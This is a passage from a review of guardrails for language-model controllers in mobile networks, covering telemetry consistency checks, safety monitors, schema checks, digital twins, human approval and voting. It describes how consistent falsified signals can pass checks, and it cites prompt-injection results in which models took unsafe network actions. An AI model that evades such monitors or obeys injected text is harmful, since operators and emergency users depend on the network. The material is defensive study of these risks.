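Falsifying one figure may create a contradiction with others. Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps*, propose a check based on this. It uses three kinds of evidence: metrics (regular numerical measurements), traces (records of individual requests or packets passing through the system) and logs. The program reduces each to a comparable feature, φ, and accepts the evidence if

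d(φ_metrics, φ_traces, φ_logs) ≤ δ.

Here d measures how much the features disagree, for example as the largest difference between any two. The engineer sets the limit δ using clean data. If the evidence fails the check, the system requests further confirmation or restricts what the agent can do.

Suppose a video slice has 50 PRBs and is using about 40% of them. The metrics report a load of 0.41. The traces show 10 Mbps of traffic, which requires 20 PRBs at the current 0.5 Mbps per PRB, or a load of 0.40. The scheduler's log records 21 PRBs in use, or 0.42. Let δ be 0.15.

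| What the attacker falsifies | Metrics | Traces | Logs | Largest difference | Accepted? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.41 | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.02 | Yes |
| Load figure, by a lot | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.50 | No |
| Load figure, by a little | 0.54 | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.14 | Yes |
| All three signals | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.02 | Yes |

A false load of 0.90 fails a consistency check if the traces show 10 Mbps of traffic, because that wouldn't fill 45 PRBs. If the attacker also changes the traces to show 22 Mbps and the log to show 44 PRBs, the false values pass just as the true ones did. Bilal and colleagues also warn that related sensors can agree and still be wrong.

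A smaller δ would catch the false load of 0.54 but cause more false alarms. Changing radio conditions also make the check harder. If the video users move to the edge of the cell and each PRB carries only 0.25 Mbps, the same traffic fills 40 PRBs. The metrics and log would correctly show a load of 0.80, but the load estimated from the traces would stay at 0.40 unless the program updated its conversion from traffic to PRBs. To do that, it would need channel measurements, which an attacker can also falsify.

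Bilal and colleagues did not test their proposal, but a similar check has worked well in a different kind of network. In *CrossCheck*, Krentsel, Iyer and colleagues (2026) studied the wide-area network that links a large cloud provider's sites. Over five years, incorrect input to the controller had caused more than a third of the network's major outages. In one case, the controller's map of the network lacked about a third of the available capacity. Simple checks had passed the map because it wasn't empty and showed some capacity in every region. Malformed data also caused problems, for example when routers began sending numbers where they had previously sent text.

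CrossCheck compares the controller's input with the routers' counters. The amount of data leaving one end of a link should match the amount arriving at the other, and a reported traffic flow should show up in the counters along its whole path. A faulty counter usually causes a disagreement in one place, while a wrong traffic estimate causes disagreements all along the path.

During four weeks on the live network, CrossCheck raised no false alarms and caught the only known incorrect input. In simulation, it also caught every traffic estimate that was wrong by at least 5%. It still raised no false alarms when up to 30% of the telemetry was missing or corrupted.

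These results may not carry over to radio control. CrossCheck becomes more accurate as a network grows, because there are more counters to compare. A single cell has far fewer. Krentsel and colleagues also designed it to find software bugs, whose errors are seldom consistent with one another, but a capable attacker would make the false records consistent.

### How many signals an attacker needs

Suppose the controller has only two signals, one showing a load of 0.4 and the other 0.9. If the attacker controls one of them, the controller can detect the attack from the disagreement but can't tell which value is false. A third signal, outside the attacker's control, would identify the false value because the two correct signals would agree. When every signal measures the load directly, the controller needs at least 2q + 1 signals to find the true value despite q false ones.

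Al-Eryani proves a version of this rule for networks in which each signal reveals only part of what is happening. The proof concerns a monitor that replaces a learned controller with a fallback policy when the network approaches an unsafe state. If the measurements contain no noise, the monitor can guarantee safety without needless interruptions only if, after any 2q signals are removed, the rest still show whether the network is safe. Otherwise, the attacker can make a safe and an unsafe network produce identical measurements, and no detector that uses those measurements can tell the two apart, however much training data or computing power it has.

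The origin of a signal matters as much as the number of signals. Al-Eryani simulated six cells in a ring, with each cell's load estimated from phone reports. Adding two counters that phones could not forge, taken from inside the base stations, allowed the monitor to tolerate one false signal anywhere. With three such counters, it could tolerate false values in all six phone-based estimates. The exact numbers depend on the layout, but they suggest that an operator should include measurements attackers can't write to, instead of only adding more signals of the same kind.

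When the signals are insufficient, the monitor can still use the fallback whenever any possible explanation of the data implies a safety risk. In the simulated attack, this kept the load within its safe range, while a monitor that accepted the explanation the attacker wanted it to believe let the load go far outside that range. But the attacker can then trigger the fallback at will, and so disable the learned controller.

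### After the alarm

None of these studies measured how a language model allocates resources after receiving false data, with or without a detector. Dayaratne and colleagues used a language model only to classify messages. Alimohammadi and colleagues protected an xApp that uses a decision tree to detect suspicious handovers, and they measured how long the defence delayed the xApp's data, not whether its decisions improved. CrossCheck ran alongside the live network without influencing it, and Al-Eryani's simulations contain no language model. *Adversarial Attacks in AI-Driven RAN Slicing* does cite experiments in which poisoned training data changed the decisions of reinforcement learning xApps.

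A high detection rate doesn't guarantee a good allocation. Suppose an attacker falsifies every report from one phone and the detector discards 98% of them. If the phone reports once a second, about one false report will get through every 50 seconds, with no true reports in between to correct it. If the controller keeps the last accepted value until a new one arrives, it will use false values continuously once the first one gets through, even though the detector is working as well as it did in the tests.

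A time limit on stored values would reduce the harm, but the controller would then have to mark expired values as missing in the language model's input. Otherwise, the attack might cause the model to hallucinate a plausible load.

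## Checking a proposed action before it is applied

The controller can still stop a wrong decision before it changes the network, whether the error began with false data or a hallucination. In *MobiLLM*, Wen, Sharma and colleagues (2025) measured how often this is necessary for a chain of language-model agents that diagnose attacks on a radio network and propose a response. In tests on traffic from attacks reproduced on a testbed, the right countermeasure was among the top three candidates in 94% of runs, but the agents called the right action in only 64%.

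### Right format, wrong action

MobiLLM divides the work among three agents. The first examines an alert, collects related measurements and logs, and decides whether there is a real attack. The second searches MITRE FiGHT, a public catalogue of attacks on mobile networks, for the entries that best match the alert, and extracts their advice on countermeasures. The third turns that advice into calls to a small set of functions that engineers wrote in advance. It can choose a function and fill in the parameters, but it can't write its own commands. If it finds no workable plan, it passes the advice to a human operator, who must also approve any change to the network's configuration.

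Wen and colleagues ran ten test cases five times each, with Gemini 2.5 Flash in every agent. Four of the cases show how loosely the diagnosis and the action were connected:

| Test case | Right entry in top three | Right entry ranked first | Right action called |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resource depletion, second case | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Blind denial of service, third case | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
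| Null cipher | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Downlink IMSI extraction | 4 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Reported average, all ten cases | 94% | 72% | 64% |

(The paper's figures contain two apparent slips. The ten first-place scores average 70%, and the null cipher entry can't have ranked first more often than it was in the top three, if both columns describe the same list.)

In the null cipher case, a misconfigured base station makes a phone turn off encryption or the integrity protection that detects altered messages. MobiLLM found the matching catalogue entry and proposed removing the two "null" options from the central unit's list of permitted algorithms. A person approved the change and the system applied it, which fixed the vulnerability.

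In the failed case, an attacker between the phone and the base station alters an early message so that the phone sends its IMSI, the subscriber's permanent identity, unencrypted. MobiLLM proposed enforcing integrity protection, which would be sensible for later messages. But that protection starts only after the phone and the network have authenticated each other, and by then the attacker already has the IMSI.

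This proposal would pass a format check, because enforcing integrity protection is a legitimate setting and a program that compares the reply with a template has no information about the order of steps in the protocol. The design might not hand the case to a person as unsolvable either, because it does that only when the agent finds no plan, and here the agent had one. Applying the change also involves restarting the radio network, so an operator who approved it would interrupt service without preventing the attack. *6G Reasoning Agent Societies* (2026) similarly notes that when a controller's agents exchange conclusions, a message can arrive intact and still contain a hallucination.

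Wen and colleagues blame the model's weak knowledge of the protocol and recommend fine-tuning, which they did not test. They also describe code that filters out malformed replies but don't report how many it caught. They leave defences against prompt injection to future work.

### Schema and range checks

A **schema** lists the fields a reply must contain and the type of value each can hold. A range check then limits the values. To see what these checks can catch, suppose the emergency services, factory robots and video share a cell with 100 PRBs. A fire breaks out, and the crews' live pictures need 30 PRBs, up from 5 on an ordinary day. The model first proposes 40 PRBs for the emergency slice, 45 for the robots and 35 for video, which adds up to 120. On another attempt it proposes 5, 45 and 50, which adds up to 100 but gives the crews a sixth of what they need.

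*Agentic AI-RAN* (He, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes a design in which a language model in the non-real-time RIC revises the slices' budgets about once a minute. Code checks each of the model's replies against a schema, the available resources and the minimum service level of each slice.

The resource limit would stop the budget of 120 PRBs. Separate ranges for each slice might not, because 40, 45 and 35 could each be acceptable alone, so the code has to check their sum. The checks would stop the second budget only if the operator had set a high enough minimum for the emergency slice. A minimum of 5, chosen for ordinary days, would let it through. A permanent minimum of 30 would stop it, but it would also keep 25 PRBs from the other slices when there is no fire.

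If a reply fails the checks, the system substitutes conservative defaults from its memory. If the model doesn't reply in time, the system returns to the last vetted policy, and the faster controllers continue with their last validated plan. Both are reasonable ways to keep a network running, but neither guarantees a suitable budget. The last vetted policy may date from before the fire and give the crews only 5 PRBs. A timeout would then leave their slice as short of capacity as the model's second proposal would.

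He and colleagues describe these output checks but don't report testing them against wrong replies. Their simulation, with 12 cells and 20 users, measured the benefit of adding the model. Resource use fell by an average of 8.83% across three slices, and the 99th-percentile delay fell by 14% to 18%. The design logs every rejection, but they don't report how many replies were rejected. There would have been about 500 replies, based on one call a minute over 50 ten-minute episodes.

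Their closest test concerns a different guardrail, a gate that checks the risk and cost of each action before a near-real-time controller takes it. Removing the gate raised energy use, signalling and the number of actions more than any other ablation did. He and colleagues attribute this to large changes whose side effects later actions had to correct. But no language model chose those actions. The size of the effect is also unclear, because the chart rescales each measure so that the best version scores 0 and the worst scores 1, which means that best and worst energy use of 100 and 101 would look as far apart as 100 and 200.

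### Typed policies at a fixed rate

A stricter approach is to limit what the model can express in the first place. In A1GENT, which Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Open RAN*, propose, each xApp publishes a typed policy, a list of the settings it accepts and the form each must take. A language model in an rApp fills in the values. One setting is the size of the step by which an xApp shifts the point where phones move from a busy cell to a quieter one:

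step = 0.5 + w × (1.5 − 0.5) decibels,

where w is the weight the policy gives to balancing load. As long as w is between 0 and 1, the step stays between 0.5 and 1.5 decibels, however badly the model chose it.

Three xApps, for user experience, load and energy, then run once a second, even if no new policy has arrived. Before any action takes effect, code limits the accumulated shift to 6 decibels in either direction, enforces waiting times between changes and caps the number of changes. If the model's reply is late or invalid, a simple formula supplies the policy values.

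In Li and colleagues' pseudocode, the xApps also query a language model, so the loop is not fully deterministic, as the paper claims it is. The xApps don't wait for a reply, but they use a valid one if it arrives. The energy xApp proposes putting a cell to sleep if measurements show that the cell is idle *or* if a valid reply recommends sleep. A wrong reply in the right format could therefore make it propose shutting down a busy cell, and the system gives energy proposals priority over those from the other two xApps. Later checks, such as a minimum number of active cells, might still prevent the shutdown. Requiring both conditions would be safer, because the model's reply could then at most block a shutdown.

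A1GENT has no slice budgets, but a typed policy for them could work in the same way. Code would reject the total of 120 but accept 5 PRBs for the emergency slice, because that is an ordinary value. If each slice could change by at most 5 PRBs a second, the emergency slice would still fall from 30 to 5 in five seconds. The gate proposed by He and colleagues blocks the reversal of a recent change for a set period, unless a hard safety limit overrides the block. This prevents the controller from switching back and forth, but it might also delay the correction of a mistake like this one.

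The evaluation simulated a traffic surge with nine cells and 20 users. During the surge, the data rate at the 10th percentile rose from 0.280 to 0.336 Mbps, while the rate at the 90th percentile fell from 2.230 to 1.080 Mbps. The operator's stated goal was to protect vulnerable users, so some loss at the top was intended, but a loss of 1.150 Mbps there is large compared with a gain of 0.056 Mbps at the bottom. The baseline used standard handover rules and none of the three xApps, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the guardrails. Li and colleagues did not inject wrong replies or report how often a limit intervened. They report that the network stayed within its limits throughout, but the code should ensure that anyway.

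### Trial on a digital twin

A digital twin can catch the second budget because it estimates what would happen to the traffic. Suppose each PRB carries 0.5 Mbps. The crews are sending 15 Mbps and 5 PRBs carry only 2.5 Mbps, so 12.5 megabits of unsent video accumulate every second. A simulation would reveal this almost immediately, if it includes the new traffic and the acceptance rule covers the emergency slice. If the twin still assumes an ordinary day's 2.5 Mbps, the budget passes. False telemetry would mislead the twin just as it misleads the model.

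*Foundation Model-Driven Agentic AI for 6G* (Ghassemi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes such a trial, called "verify-then-act". A language model breaks an operator's request into goals for smaller, specialised agents, and a simplified digital twin tests each command before the agents apply it. If the test can't finish in time, the system rejects the command and uses a safe fallback.

Ghassemi and colleagues found that trying a command in the twin took 85 milliseconds in an emulation on one workstation, excluding network delays. In 95% of cases, Llama-3.1-8B took at most 0.85 seconds to divide up a request and select agents, so one trial adds only about a tenth to that time. Trying ten candidate budgets one after another would double the original time. Even 85 milliseconds is far too long for the shortest near-real-time loops, so they use the twin only for commands whose decision cycles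 last seconds to minutes, while local agents continue fast control without waiting.

Their emulation did include some bad inputs. A range check rejected requests with constraints outside the permitted limits, and an agent refused a goal that required it to make decisions at a pace it couldn't manage. The paper gives no counts, and rejecting an operator's request is different from catching a model's mistaken answer to a valid one. For the twin, the paper reports only the time it took, 85 milliseconds, and a twin that approved every command could take just as long. Its value as a check depends on how many harmful commands it stops and how many good ones it rejects, and nobody measured either rate.

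Ghassemi and colleagues would keep adjusting the twin to match what happens on the network. That should correct frequent errors, but fires in a cell are rare, so there would be few chances to correct errors about them. A twin is also used as a planning aid in work by He and colleagues, who report that removing it did moderate harm on average and more in rare events such as sudden crowds. Those events are also the hardest to simulate accurately, because there is little past data to calibrate against. When their twin diverges too far from the network, their design makes smaller changes and relies on live measurements alone.

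### Human approval

A human reviewer may know about a fire that the controller's data doesn't show. In *LLM-Based Net Analyzer rApp for Explainable and Safe Automation in O-RAN*, Ngo, Ngo and colleagues (2026) tried human approval on a physical 5G testbed with two indoor cells. They deliberately chose poor handover settings that made a robot dog walking near the boundary keep switching between the cells, which disrupted its video.

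GPT-4.1-mini read a batch of handover events, then requested the relevant logs and current settings. It concluded that the settings were too sensitive and proposed new ones for the operator to approve. The model could use only restricted query tools, and separate software changed the settings after the operator approved. The video was steadier than in a run without the rApp.

This was run once each way, and the proposal was apparently good, so the operator never had to recognise a bad one. The experiment shows that the approval step works mechanically, but not whether it catches errors. The researchers had also created the fault themselves, which would make the diagnosis unusually easy to judge.

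In the published example, the confirmation message doesn't match the model's recommendation. The model recommends an offset of 4 decibels, a hysteresis (an extra margin against switching back) of 4 decibels and a delay of 320 milliseconds. After the operator approves, the confirmation message lists 6, 4 and 3, without units. The numbers may be codes on another scale, or the two examples may come from different sessions, since Ngo and colleagues describe the dialogue as simplified. Either way, a reader can't confirm that the system applied what the operator approved. An approval screen should show the exact values that the software will write, in the same units as the recommendation.

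In the slicing example, an operator who knows about the fire would immediately reject a budget of 5 PRBs, but one who sees only three numbers and a fluent explanation might approve it, especially since the agents that Pasquini and colleagues attacked added convincing true details to false diagnoses. Ordinary code could help by displaying each slice's current demand next to its proposed budget. The cellular experts who evaluated MobiLLM's plans recognised that integrity protection would come too late, but they were assessing known attacks for a study. An operator on a night shift may have many alerts and little time.

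Requiring human approval also limits how often the model can act. Revising one cell's budget every minute would take 1,440 approvals a day. Ghassemi and colleagues reserve human approval for rare, high-impact actions, such as replacing an agent. But the budget that leaves the emergency crews with too little capacity looks like a routine change, so it could be applied without approval.

### Agreement between samples and models

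Software can ask for second opinions far more often than a person can give them. One method is to send the model the same prompt several times, with some randomness in the replies, and act on the most common answer. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) cites a gain from 56.5% to 74.4% on school mathematics problems with 40 samples. If each sample is right with probability p, independently of the others, a majority of three is right with probability

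p³ + 3p²(1 − p).

With p at 0.8, this is 0.896. The gain is smaller if the samples share errors. Suppose that every sample makes the same mistake on 10% of prompts, and each is right 89% of the time on the rest. A single sample is still right 80% of the time, but a vote of three is right only 87% of the time, and adding more samples cannot raise that above 90%.

The slicing example is a prompt of this kind. If the telemetry still shows an ordinary day's demand, every sample will probably give the emergency slice about 5 PRBs, and the agreement will look reassuring. *Teaming LLMs to Detect and Mitigate Hallucinations* (2025) describes more generally how a model that consistently repeats a wrong answer can win the vote and make that answer seem reliable.

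Allocations are hard to vote on because an exact vote would count emergency budgets of 29, 30 and 31 PRBs as three different answers, though they are practically the same. The program would need to group similar budgets or take a median, then check the total again, because the medians of three valid allocations might not add up to 100.

A limited search found no wireless experiment that measured how well voting catches wrong allocations. *Large Language Models for Next-Generation Wireless Network Management* (2025) recommends combining votes with verification for wireless optimisation, but the accuracy gain it cites, up to 18%, comes from mathematics benchmarks. Mayhoub and colleagues describe a related design, a slicing framework called CAIF, in which one language-model agent interprets the operator's request and another evaluates it before the system turns it into a formal contract.

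Using different models should make shared errors less common, and *Teaming LLMs to Detect and Mitigate Hallucinations* reports that many combinations of models substantially outperformed repeated samples from one. But *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that two models often give the same answer when both are wrong, especially if they are accurate or related. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote of 15 models scored 84.3% and the best single model scored 90.5%, although for 98.4% of the questions at least one model was right.

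The effect on numerical estimates is easy to calculate. If n models' errors are equally large and each pair has correlation r, averaging their answers multiplies the typical error by

√[(1 + (n − 1)r) / n].

Averaging the outputs of three equally accurate models would cut the standard deviation of the error by 42% if their errors were independent. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) measured an average correlation of 0.77 between three models' forecasting errors, which would reduce the cut to 8%. Forecasts and legal questions differ from physical resource block (PRB) budgets, so the correlation in radio control could be higher or lower.

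Majority voting over several samples strengthens whichever tendency the model already has. An injected prompt gives every sample the same misleading text. If each sample independently follows the attacker with probability 0.9, a majority of five does so 99% of the time, but if the probability is 0.2, the majority does so only 6% of the time.

The *NetInjectBench* results show the same for different models. Without a defence, Qwen took an unsafe action in 77 of the 80 attacks and Mistral in 74, so both did in at least 71. Assuming that misled models chose the same action, a vote among the three models would have failed against at least 89% of the attacks. With markers around the untrusted text, Llama and Mistral failed five times in total, so a majority could have failed in at most five attacks, or 6%. A vote would have helped there because two of the three models resisted nearly every attack.

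### The dispute over determinism

None of these checks makes a language model predictable, and some engineers would rather keep it out of critical decisions. Gajjar and Shah describe this objection in their position paper before answering it. Mobile networks support emergency services and autonomous transport, and a hallucinated routing policy or a faulty configuration script could cause a nationwide outage. On this view, fixed rules and narrow models with bounded outputs are inherently safer.

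Some designers of language-model controllers share part of the concern. Li and colleagues criticise AgentRAN, an earlier system in which language-model agents break operators' goals into smaller control tasks. They say its non-deterministic decisions leave open questions about stability and safety. *6G* (2026) argues that time-critical control should stay within limits that engineers have validated separately and should not require consulting a language model for each action.

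Gajjar and Shah reply that software should treat a model's output as a proposal, verify it against logical constraints and technical standards, and then try it on a digital twin. They add that narrow models can also be unsafe, because they can act confidently and wrongly in conditions their training didn't cover.

The reply is convincing where checking an answer is much easier than finding one. Noh and colleagues' program, for example, could score an assignment of users to channels but could not find the best assignment itself. The reply is less convincing for the emergency slice that was left with too little capacity. A verifier can reject an allocation of 5 PRBs only if someone has specified how much the slice needs during a fire. Once that rule exists, ordinary code can reserve the capacity directly, though the model could still divide up the rest.

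Determinism, which the critics prefer, does not ensure that a decision is right. A rule that always gives the emergency slice 5 PRBs is deterministic, but it leaves the crews without enough capacity at every fire. Turning off the randomness in a language model likewise makes its replies more repeatable without making them right. The real advantage of a simple rule is that engineers can work out in advance what it will do across a range of conditions. With a language model, they may learn little from a successful test about how it will respond to the next prompt. The Llama detector described earlier caught every attack when the data fields appeared in a short phrase, and none when commas separated them.

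A simulation by He and colleagues offers some support for the complaint about narrow models. A conventional reinforcement learning agent needed less signalling and fewer actions than their full controller, but did worse on service targets and long delays. However, the faster parts of their controller ran without a language model, and the comparison included no hand-written rule. A more direct test would expose a well-designed rule and a verified language model to the same unexpected events and count the harmful actions each let through.

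Gajjar and Shah are more cautious about deployment than their title suggests. They conclude that such systems will remain too vulnerable for real networks without provable limits on what the model can do and further research into guardrails based on formal logic. They also leave millisecond scheduling to conventional agents, as the critics would. The remaining disagreement is mainly about slower decisions, such as slice budgets, where a twin or a person has time to check a proposal but often has no complete rule for judging it.
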